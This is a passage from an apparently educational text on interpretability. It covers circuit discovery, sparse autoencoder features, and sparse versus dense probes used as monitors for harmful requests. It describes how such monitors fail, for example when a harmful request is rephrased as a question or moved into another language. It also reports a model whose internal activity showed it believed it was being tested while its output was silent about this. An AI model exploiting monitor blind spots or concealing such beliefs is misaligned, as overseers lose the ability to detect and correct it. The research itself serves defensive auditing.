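An auditor who has a language model's weights can examine its internal activity as well as query it. The model turns each word into a list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer to predict the next word. A circuit is a small part of this computation that produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Its nodes are components of the model, and its edges run from each component to the later ones it influences.

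A model has far more possible edges than anyone can examine, so finding a circuit is another selection problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the lasso to this problem with a method called CircuitLasso.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The nodes could be single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given word. If h is the layer's activity and z the list of features, the autoencoder computes

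z = σ(Wh + b) and ĥ = Vz + c

where σ sets negative values to zero. Training chooses W, V, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term makes the features reproduce the original activity. The second is the lasso's penalty, applied to the features' activity instead of to coefficients.

In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, each layer's activity is a list of 768 numbers. Yin and colleagues used autoencoders that turn this list into 32,768 features. One feature responds to words ending in "-self". In the sentence "He said that himself was hungry", its value is 1.35 on "himself" and drops to zero if "him" replaces that word.

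In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders whose features failed to reproduce between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the model's activity. A method that selects only among features can't find anything in that remainder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by going back to neurons. They found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of autoencoder features, provided that researchers read each neuron before the layer mixes the neurons' outputs. About 200 neurons almost fully accounted for how one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 matches verbs to their subjects.

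### Regression on recorded activity

CircuitLasso runs many sentences through the model, records the activity of every feature and averages it over the words of each sentence. It then takes each feature j in a later layer and fits a lasso that predicts it from the features of an earlier layer:

Σ (zⱼ − Σᵢ aᵢⱼzᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢⱼ|

The first sum runs over the sentences. A nonzero aᵢⱼ counts as an edge from feature i to feature j. The direction is known because later layers can't affect earlier ones. A final regression connects the features to the outcome of interest. GPT-2 small has 32,768², or about 1.07 billion, possible edges between two neighbouring layers.

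Yin and colleagues treat these regressions as a surrogate. They acknowledge that the model isn't linear and that the regressions omit some paths of influence, and they warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. They also note that the penalty removes weak links even when those links are real.

Rarely active inputs are a bigger problem here than in a hospital's records, because autoencoder features are designed to be active rarely. Yin and colleagues used 8,551 sentences for GPT-2 small. If a feature is active in only nine of them, its standard deviation is about 0.03 times its usual value when active, so the lasso keeps it only if its coefficient is very large. Features that tend to occur in the same sentences are also correlated, which can distort the selection as it does with credit files.

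### Attribution patching

The main alternative is to alter a component and see what changes. Marks and colleagues give the example of the phrases "The teacher" and "The teachers". The quantity to explain is

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

where P is the probability that the model gives to the next word. Activation patching runs the model on "The teacher", replaces one feature's activity with its value from "The teachers", and records the change in m. This measures the feature's influence directly, but every feature needs its own run.

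Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

estimated effect = slope of m with respect to the feature × change in the feature

The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly with a feature's activity. Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) find that most of the error comes from curvature in the rest of the network. Suppose m equals the square of a feature's activity, and the activity goes from 0 to 1. The true effect is 1, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0 and the feature drops out of the circuit. A variant called EAP-ig averages the slope over several points between 0 and 1 and gets close to 1. Zhang and Wang instead add a term for the curvature, which gives exactly 1 in this example.

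Such errors are common. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the effects that activation patching measured.

CircuitLasso is fast because it doesn't use gradients or alter the model. But its edges only show that one feature helps to predict another in the recorded sentences, so its user is in the same position as an auditor who has only a log. In GPT-2 small, it drew an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, which probably arose because the two concepts often share a sentence. The influence is impossible in "He said that himself was hungry", because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and its activity on "himself" can't depend on the later word "hungry". CircuitLasso can't detect this because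 it averages over the words of a sentence, which hides their order.

### A test on known circuits

Counting a method's errors requires models whose circuits are known in advance. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 such models for *InterpBench*. For each model, they assign every step of a simple program to a component of a small network similar to a language model. During training, they repeatedly replace a component's activity with its value from another input. If the component has an assigned step, the output must change exactly as it would in the program; otherwise, it must stay the same.

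Yin and colleagues ran CircuitLasso on 17 of these models. Sixteen perform small algorithmic tasks, and the other predicts who receives something, for example by completing "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with "Ann". They compared CircuitLasso with EAP-ig, the strongest baseline, and EAP, which is attribution patching with a single slope. Missed and false edges in the table are averages over the 16 algorithmic tasks.

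| Method | Wrong edges per task, all 17 tasks | Running time per task | Missed edges | False edges | Missed edges as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 2.23 | 0.85 | 72% |

By these figures, CircuitLasso is nearly as accurate as EAP-ig and takes a third of the time. The two methods made the same number of errors on 11 of the 16 algorithmic tasks. A version of CircuitLasso that fits curves made slightly fewer errors, 2.84 per task, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version.

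The average error counts look small partly because the circuits are small. The 16 algorithmic circuits have only 53 edges in total. CircuitLasso missed about 30 of these (57 percent) and EAP-ig about 26 (50 percent). CircuitLasso found none of the true edges in four tasks, and in at least two of those it reported no edges. EAP-ig found none in one task. The 17th task was harder. The overall averages imply that CircuitLasso made about 16 errors on it, nearly a third of its total, but the breakdown into missed and false edges doesn't include these errors.

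Most of the edges CircuitLasso reported were real, and all the false ones came from two tasks. An auditor can therefore give some weight to a reported edge but very little to the absence of one. Yin and colleagues consider false edges the more serious error in practice, which makes sense for a researcher who wants to describe a mechanism and would waste time on a wrong lead. Missed edges are worse for an auditor, who can check a reported edge by patching it.

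Gupta and colleagues warn that their test models are tiny and perform one task each, so results may not carry over to large models. They also think a method that can't recover circuits in these models won't do so in a large one. The gradients in these models are unusually small, which may put EAP at a disadvantage.

Yin and colleagues also traced circuits in GPT-2 small, using sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not. About 14 percent of the coefficients in the last regression, or roughly 4,600, had an absolute value of at least 0.41. The published diagram reflects both the lasso's selection and the researchers' choice to start from four features that people could interpret. Because the last regression predicts the linguists' labels, a large coefficient shows that a feature is useful for judging grammar, but not whether GPT-2 uses it for that.

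To check the circuits, the team removed features from GPT-2 itself and found that the circuits accounted for its behaviour about as well as those of Marks and colleagues. The team removed edges only from its own regressions, so that test can't confirm that GPT-2 has those edges.

### Omissions by other methods

Methods other than the lasso can also miss edges. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways attribution patching can miss important components. In one, called cancellation, a feature raises the output by one route and lowers it by another, so the estimated total can be close to zero even though both routes matter.

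A circuit can fail because of a single omission. In a verb-agreement test in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the circuit found by edge attribution patching (EAP) overlapped heavily with the one found by activation patching but reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, probably because it lacked one crucial edge.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) compares six methods on GPT-2 small, using the task of naming the recipient. Researchers had already worked out by hand which attention heads, the components that move information between words, take part in this task. EAP and EAP-ig found 60 percent of these heads, the best method found 67 percent, and one method found none.

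The method that found none of the known heads had the best faithfulness score. When the researchers switched off everything outside its circuit, the model still performed the task fully. The method that found 67 percent of the known heads scored only 0.22 on the same test, where 1 is perfect. The first circuit could still be correct, because the hand-made account may be incomplete and GPT-2 may have more than one way to do the task. But an auditor can't use a high faithfulness score to rule out missing components.

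Faithfulness scores can also be higher for the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same method on the InterpBench models. The worse circuit got the higher score in 2.5 percent of comparisons for EAP-ig and 16.2 percent for another method. For a third method, ACDC, the figure was 8.4 percent when the researchers switched components off by substituting activity from another input, and 51.9 percent when they set the activity to zero.

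### Gender features in biographies

The most favourable evidence for CircuitLasso comes from an experiment that Marks and colleagues designed. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could rely on gender instead of profession without losing accuracy on its training data. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier used features from Pythia-70M, a small open model, and was right for only 24.4 percent of the group it handled worst.

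Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-70M and two larger models from Google. They fitted a lasso-penalised classifier to the autoencoder features of one layer and ranked the features by coefficient size. People then read the texts that activated the top features, picked out the features related to gender, and set those to zero. In a second version, the team then retrained the classifier on the same biographies.

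| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected | 41 | 55 | 59 |
| Gender predictability, original classifier | 87.4% | 79.5% | 78.2% |
| Gender predictability, gender features removed | 50.1% | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| Gender predictability, removed and retrained | 50.6% | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy, original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, gender features removed | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
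| Worst-group accuracy, removed and retrained | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |

Gender predictability is how accurately a person's gender can be guessed from the classifier's representations, so 50 percent is chance. Removing the features brought it close to chance in all three models. Retraining hardly raised it, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training biographies. Profession-related features predicted the labels equally well, so the classifier could fit them without using gender. For Gemma-2-9B, selecting the features took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the method of Marks and colleagues, not counting the time people spent reading.

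Although gender could be predicted only at chance level, the classifier was still less accurate for some groups than others. Before retraining, the Gemma-2-2B classifier's accuracy was 77.5 percent overall but only 50.5 percent for its worst group, so a reviewer needs both figures.

The selected set is more trustworthy here than in the test on known circuits, because the lasso fit is itself the classifier. The remaining risk is that people reading the features could miss a proxy for gender because its label looks harmless. The experiment uses only one layer, so it tests sparse selection among features rather than circuit tracing. Yin and colleagues describe the experiment as a demonstration of usefulness.

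The people interpreting the features also knew to look for gender. Marks and colleagues argue that their procedure doesn't depend on this, since it only requires someone to judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. They judged 55 of the 67 features in their Pythia-70M circuit irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. Someone who hadn't been told to look for gender would probably have objected to those features too. But the researchers had built the dataset around gender, and neither team ran a blinded test like Liu and Yang's, which would show how often people notice a problem that nobody has pointed out to them.

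### Features that predict and features that influence

In the biography experiment, the classifier reads the features directly, so every feature with a nonzero coefficient influences the output. Inside a language model, more layers of computation come between a feature and the output, so a feature can predict the output without influencing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that a causal claim requires altering the feature and measuring how the model changes.

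Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma 2 models separately on how closely they follow the input and how strongly they promote related words in the output. Few features scored high on both. Features in early layers mostly followed the input, while features in late layers mostly affected the output. A feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", but turning it up either did nothing or made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero, yet turning it up produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. An auditor would misjudge both features if they went by the words that activate them.

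In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026), Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues tested whether features that predict a model's mistakes also cause them. They gave two Gemma 3 models multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Features at the last word of the prompt predicted errors moderately well, ranking a wrong answer as riskier than a correct one 71.5 percent of the time. The team discarded features that mainly tracked the topic, the format or the order of the options. They then altered the most promising remaining features one at a time, setting them to zero, setting them to their average or increasing them.

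Of 41,280 alterations to the text of the question or its options, 102 changed the model's answer. Of these, 35 turned a wrong answer into the correct one, 36 did the reverse, and 31 replaced one wrong answer with another. The selected features corrected 0.19 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06 percent for randomly chosen features. At the last word of the prompt, however, the selected features shifted the model's preference between answers less than random ones did.

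Large effects were not a reliable sign either. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, whose features shifted the model's preference more than ten times as much as the features from their own method. But 95.5 percent of the HalluSAE features failed the check for topic and format, and altering them didn't correct errors detectably more often. HalluSAE also predicted errors only slightly better than a classifier built on random features, so good prediction is weak evidence that a method has found anything special.

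Prediction is enough for a monitor that only has to flag harmful requests, but an auditor who wants to know what a model relies on needs evidence of influence. Altering one feature at a time can understate that influence, because changing one of ten features that carry the same information may have almost no effect. When Marks and colleagues removed 55 features together, accuracy for the worst group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 percent before any retraining. An auditor should therefore alter related features as a group before concluding that none of them matters.

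A feature can also have influence that its recorded activity doesn't reveal. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) studied a small artificial model in which two concepts sometimes share one feature, with opposite signs. The autoencoder passes only positive values, so the feature is active for one concept and stays at zero for the other. Pushing the feature in the negative direction still produces the second concept, but a lasso fitted to the recorded activity can't detect this effect. In GPT-2 small, Bal found a closely matching feature for seven of 83 concepts, and one of those seven features never became active when its concept was present.

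## Detecting harmful intent from a few internal features

A monitor for harmful requests only has to predict harm. The usual monitor is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the language model's internal activity. Running it takes little extra compute because the model already computes that activity to answer the request. If the probe uses only a few features and selection leaves out an important one, the probe can miss harmful requests.

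### Dense and k-sparse probes

A dense probe uses every number in one layer's activity. If h₁, h₂ and so on are those numbers, its score is

θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + … + b

and training chooses the weights θ and the constant b. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model that appears in most of these studies, has 3,584 numbers per layer, so the probe has 3,584 weights, and reading them reveals very little.

A k-sparse probe has the same form, but its inputs are k features from a sparse autoencoder, with k typically between 1 and 128. A person can look up what kind of text activates each feature. Researchers usually choose the k features either by ranking all features by the difference between their average activity on harmful and harmless prompts and keeping the top k, or by using the lasso.

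Many researchers expected k-sparse probes to generalise better than dense probes, as well as being easier to read. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit any quirk that separates harmful from harmless prompts in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features, such as "violence" or "danger", would have to use the relevant concepts and should therefore keep working on unfamiliar prompts.

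### Google DeepMind's experiment

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this idea on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They used probes to detect prompts in which the user wanted help with something harmful, even if the model would have complied.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team made the task harder by adding jailbreak text to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only for the text's word count. This gave 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation.

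Another 3,850 prompts tested generalisation. They came from other sources, including a collection of harmless requests that sound toxic, and used jailbreaks and innocuous tasks absent from the training data.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training data well. With several features, the probes became nearly perfect on familiar prompts. (According to the post's summary, this takes about 20 features, but according to its results section, five close most of the gap.) These probes did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

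Smith and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder's training data included too few conversations, so they trained it further on chat data. That closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

They offer four possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be one that the autoencoder represents messily. Some of the concepts may have no feature at all. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as meaningful ones, in which case a short list of features would not particularly tend to contain the meaningful ones. The team guesses that the cause is a mixture of these.

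### The same comparison on 113 datasets

A single task could have been a bad match for sparse features, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their sparse probes were logistic regressions with a lasso penalty on 16 or 128 preselected features. They compared these with a dense probe, which is an ordinary logistic regression on the model's original activity, and with four other standard classifiers that used the same activity.

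The team tested whether having sparse probes available helps a practitioner. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They did this once with sparse probes among the candidates and once without. Under ordinary conditions, a sparse probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score.

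Sparse probes had a better chance of winning in difficult conditions, so the team tried four:

- **Little data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** positive examples made up between 5 and 95 percent of the data.
- **Wrong labels:** the team flipped up to half the training labels.
- **Shifted prompts:** in eight tasks, the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

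Sparse probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of the settings. For wrong labels and shifted prompts, validation data would have been misleading, so the team compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression, which had the higher average score in both.

Despite these averages, sparse probes beat every competitor on 2.2 percent of the datasets. But a practitioner would have to know in advance which datasets those were, and choosing by validation score didn't identify them reliably.

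### OpenAI's more favourable result

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reached a friendlier conclusion the following month. They probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their sparse probes took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the passage, kept about 1,000 of roughly 512,000 features and applied a lasso penalty. With enough training data, these probes generally beat dense probes that used only the activity at the last word. (Sentiment was an exception when data were scarce, probably because the last word already carried most of the signal.)

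Some of that advantage may come from reading the whole passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues let their sparse probes do the same, the share of datasets on which those probes beat the other methods rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent once the other methods included a dense probe that learns which words to attend to. Tillman and Mossing didn't test such a probe, but they found that dense probes did worse when given the highest value of each raw number across the passage.

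The three studies mostly agree on generalisation. Tillman and Mossing tested the harassment and violence probes on two shifts each, from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations. In two of the four cases, the sparse probes did worse than ordinary dense probes with the same accuracy on familiar data. The language shift caused most of the problems. A dense probe generalised best when the researchers first asked the model whether the passage contained harassment or violence, then probed its activity. This takes extra computation for every passage.

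Tillman and Mossing saw no change in performance when they replaced the lasso penalty with the ridge penalty, which sets no weights to zero.

### Three causes of failure

A k-sparse probe can fail because the autoencoder has no feature for the concept, because the concept is spread over many features, or because the selected features work only on the training data. A better selection method can fix only the last problem.

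**A missing feature.** Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. This probe didn't select features, so any loss in performance had to come from the autoencoder. The loss was about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the probe ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039. The k-sparse probes also improved after this training, which changed the features but not how the team selected them, so their improvement also points to the autoencoder as a source of the loss.

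*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how an autoencoder computes its features. In a small artificial example, some pairs of concepts occurred together in training, and a new pair appeared in the test. Even autoencoders trained with the correct answers failed to reconstruct the new pair. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few features separately for each pattern of activity, succeeded. Linear probes can also fail on new combinations when there are more concepts than numbers to represent them.

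**A spread-out concept.** Suppose that each of 100 features is, on average, 0.4 standard deviations more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. For simplicity, let the features be otherwise independent and normally distributed. A probe that adds up k of them has an AUROC of

Φ(0.4 × √(k/2))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value.

| Features used | AUROC |
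|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.998 |

All the features are equally good, so every choice of 20 gives 0.90. Only a longer list would raise that figure, but it would be harder to read. How much this matters depends on the concept. Tillman and Mossing found that ten features were competitive for detecting harassment when data was plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that a probe for politicians needed all eight features it was given.

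Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their two datasets responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, whereas the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe that used that feature would do well on the training data and on validation data from the same sources, but fail when someone phrased a harmful request as a question.

When harmful examples are scarce, the list can also fill with features that match them by chance. Suppose a monitor's builder has three harmful examples and an autoencoder with 16,384 features, each active on a random 10 percent of prompts. About 16 features will be active on all three by coincidence, enough to fill a 16-feature probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with one to ten positive examples, using all the negative examples instead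 of an equal number raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. But more negative examples can't show whether a feature was active on all three harmful prompts by coincidence.

### What better selection can repair

Some selection errors come from the ranking formula. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that ranking features by the difference in their average activity between classes favours those with large values, even if they separate the classes poorly. For example, suppose feature A has an activity of 50 whenever it is on, and is on for 30 percent of harmful prompts and 26 percent of harmless ones. Feature B has an activity of only 2 when on, but is on for 90 percent of harmful prompts and 5 percent of harmless ones. The differences in average activity are 2.0 for A and 1.7 for B, so A ranks higher. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) avoids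 this by comparing how often each feature is on in each class, which gives differences of 0.04 for A and 0.85 for B.

A better selection method can't help if the training data lack the necessary information. Smith and colleagues selected features in two ways, by average difference and with the lasso, and the results were generally similar. Both methods used the same prompts, so neither could distinguish an accidental pattern from a meaningful one if the two patterns separated the classes equally well.

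Human judgement can make up for some gaps in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with a language model in place of a person. The model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the researchers dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted prompts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. The AUROC had fallen by much more than that between familiar and shifted prompts, so irrelevant features weren't the main cause of the drop.

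One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't respond to the French translation. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't specify English. The autoencoder may have another feature for the French phrase, but that feature would be inactive on English training data, so no method using only that data could select it. A few French examples might be enough to find it. If there is no such feature, the autoencoder needs retraining.

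A reviewer with some labelled examples of unfamiliar prompts can work out which cause applies. They should first use part of those examples to reselect the k features and refit the probe. If the probe then does well on the remaining examples, selection was the problem. If not, they should increase k. If performance recovers only when k is large, that suggests the concept is spread across many features. If a dense probe is still clearly better even with every feature included, the autoencoder has probably lost information that the task needs.

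### Features as a source of hypotheses

Sparse features can help people notice problems with their data, even when classifiers built on those features perform worse. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have spotted the question marks with only dense probes. They then removed this and other accidental patterns from the data. The dense probe also learned from the cleaned data, which made the comparison harder for the sparse probes.

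Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one of the strongest features responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and judged 25 percent of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a 128-feature probe or logistic regression, perhaps because it had less freedom to learn the wrong labels.

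Dense probes could find both faults too. A logistic regression probe run over 2.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text scored punctuation highest. But in a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels say that the features made the faults considerably easier to find. They also expect the dense method to fail when the accidental pattern is only the second or third strongest, since a dense probe gives a single score instead of listing features separately as a sparse probe does.

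Marks, whose team designed the biography experiment, objects to treating these results as a test of sparse autoencoders. He argues that the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that even a perfect set of features might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. He would rather test uses that rely on human judgement of the features, as the biography experiment did. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against sparse features if they can't do it and dense probes can.

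Marks has also become less confident about the biography experiment. Deleting gendered words from the biographies works well too, so the task was easier than he had thought. He still sees a use for features when nobody can collect data that separate the unwanted pattern from the intended one, because anyone who has such data can train a better dense probe instead.

### Sparse and dense probes in 2026

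Sparse probes have outperformed dense ones in some recent comparisons, particularly where the dense probe had too little data. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) compared probes that predicted whether a prompt required the model to use a tool. A sparse probe with 151 inputs had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.880 for a dense probe with 94,720 inputs. The dense probe fitted its only 900 training prompts almost perfectly, so it had probably learned a lot of noise. Smith and colleagues had more training prompts, and their dense probe had far fewer inputs.

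Sparse features may also help when there are no harmful examples to learn from. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) studies how to detect prompts that differ from known safe ones. Switching one detection method from the model's original activations to sparse features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. This is useful for detecting unforeseen kinds of harm, but the score is far below what dense probes achieve with good labels.

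Spanioli and David build monitors from short rules that treat each feature as either on or off and combine a few of them with "and", "or", "not" and "exactly one of". Over 24 tasks on Gemma 2 9B, the rules used 3.8 features on average and were right 80.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.7 percent for a probe on all of the roughly 16,000 features of one layer. The best dense probe was more accurate than both.

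The short rules had an advantage in this comparison because they could use features from any layer and any part of the prompt. When Spanioli and David restricted rules of up to five operations to the same layer and last word as the full probe, the rules were 7.6 percentage points less accurate. The selection step ranks features one at a time, so it can drop two features that matter only in combination, as marginal screening of credit inputs can.

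Retraining the autoencoder can change which features are available to select. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the language model. In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. The cause was a few extremely large values in the language model's activations, which each autoencoder divided among its features differently. Handling those values separately raised the share of top features that recurred to between 73 and 99.5 percent. The problem was small in Gemma 2 9B, so it probably doesn't explain the earlier results on that model.

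Dense probes are less dependable than DeepMind's near-perfect score suggests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that, on an independent set of prompts, these probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A monitor also needs a score threshold for raising an alarm, and thresholds set on one dataset didn't transfer to another. AUROC doesn't measure this problem because it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

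### What the laboratories use now

After getting these results, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept the autoencoders as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had moved by December 2025 from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on more immediate safety problems.

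Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, says that the team used to aim mainly to explain models fully in terms of readable components. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including investigating why models have misbehaved. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity.

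Some of the newer tools describe that activity in sentences instead of selecting features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's activity reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. A description could therefore omit something important that contributes little to the activity.

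## Methods for finding inputs that selection left out

The simplest way to look for omissions is to lower λ, but the list of selected inputs soon grows too long to check. The two best-known targeted methods, stability selection and knockoffs, offer guarantees mainly against false inclusions, which are less serious in an audit than false omissions. A search for substitutes and the debiased lasso address false omissions more directly, though neither finds all of them.

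### Searching for substitutes

Hara and Maehara (2016), in *Finding Alternate Features in Lasso*, look for inputs that the lasso dropped because it kept similar ones. For a selected input i and an unselected input j, their method works as follows:

1. Set the coefficient of i to zero and leave all the other coefficients as they are.
2. Find the coefficient for j that minimises the lasso's objective (the error plus the penalty).
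3. If that coefficient isn't zero, list j as an alternate for i. Score the swap by how much the objective has risen since the original fit.

A small rise means j is a close substitute. The program can skip most pairs, because the coefficient of j stays at zero unless its covariance with the new error exceeds λ. In one of Hara and Maehara's tests, this check reduced the number of problems from about 450,000 to 53.

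The search would have helped in Zhao and Yu's example, where the score is 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the lasso at λ = 1 keeps x₂ and the irrelevant x₃. Removing x₃ leaves an error of 2x₁ + 2.2x₂, whose covariance with x₁ is 2. This exceeds λ, so the search lists x₁, the missing input, as an alternate for x₃. The objective rises from 3.6 to 4.72, but much of that rise comes from holding the coefficient of x₂ fixed. If that coefficient could also adjust, the objective would rise only to 4.0, so a large rise in the search's results is weak evidence that two inputs are poor substitutes.

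Hara and Maehara tried the search on 1,187 newsgroup posts about medicine or space, which their lasso-penalised classifier sorted by topic using 31 of 21,369 words. One of the 31 was "space", and its closest alternate was "shuttle". Another was "gordon", whose alternates included "banks", "skepticism" and "shameful". Those words, and all 12 of the closest alternates, come from the signature of Gordon Banks, who posted often in the medical group. The alternates showed that the classifier had learned to recognise one person's signature, which might not have been clear from "gordon" alone. The classifier may do badly on posts without that signature.

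An auditor can also test a protected trait as a replacement for a selected input, even if the lasso wasn't allowed to use the trait. In the earlier example, replacing the postcode measure with the trait it stands in for lowers the objective by 0.06, which is a good reason to suspect that the measure is a proxy.

The search finds only inputs that can replace a selected one. For the credit score that equals income minus 0.8 times debt, the lasso selects only income at λ = 0.2. Debt has no covariance with the score, so it can't replace income and the search misses it. The search also misses the portable-scanner flag, which is unrelated to the other inputs. Removing one of those inputs leaves the flag's standardised effect at 0.199, still below λ. Hara and Maehara swap only one input at a time, and they leave open when the search finds the true alternates.

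### Stability selection

In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) proposed running the lasso on many random halves of the data. About 100 runs are enough in practice. An input's selection frequency is the share of runs in which the lasso selects it, and the method keeps the inputs whose frequency reaches a cutoff, usually between 60 and 90 percent.

The expected number of false inclusions is then at most

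q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where q is the average number of inputs selected in a run, π is the cutoff and p is the number of candidates. For the bank's 4,000 candidates and a cutoff of 90 percent, a lasso that selects about 57 inputs per run produces at most one false inclusion on average. The proof assumes that the lasso does at least as well as random guessing, and that the irrelevant inputs are interchangeable, so that none is more likely to be selected than another. Real inputs needn't satisfy the second assumption, but Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the bound held up well on real data.

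They illustrated the method with 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, using the activity levels of 4,088 genes as inputs. For all but six genes, they shuffled the values across the samples, making those genes irrelevant. A lasso with a cross-validated λ included 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency, four of the six intact genes ranked above every shuffled one. When they also varied each gene's penalty at random from run to run, all six did.

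The bound doesn't limit false omissions, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that the method may miss inputs with small coefficients. An effect below λ in the full data will usually be below λ in most of the halves too, so resampling does little to help find the portable-scanner flag.

### How near-copies split the vote

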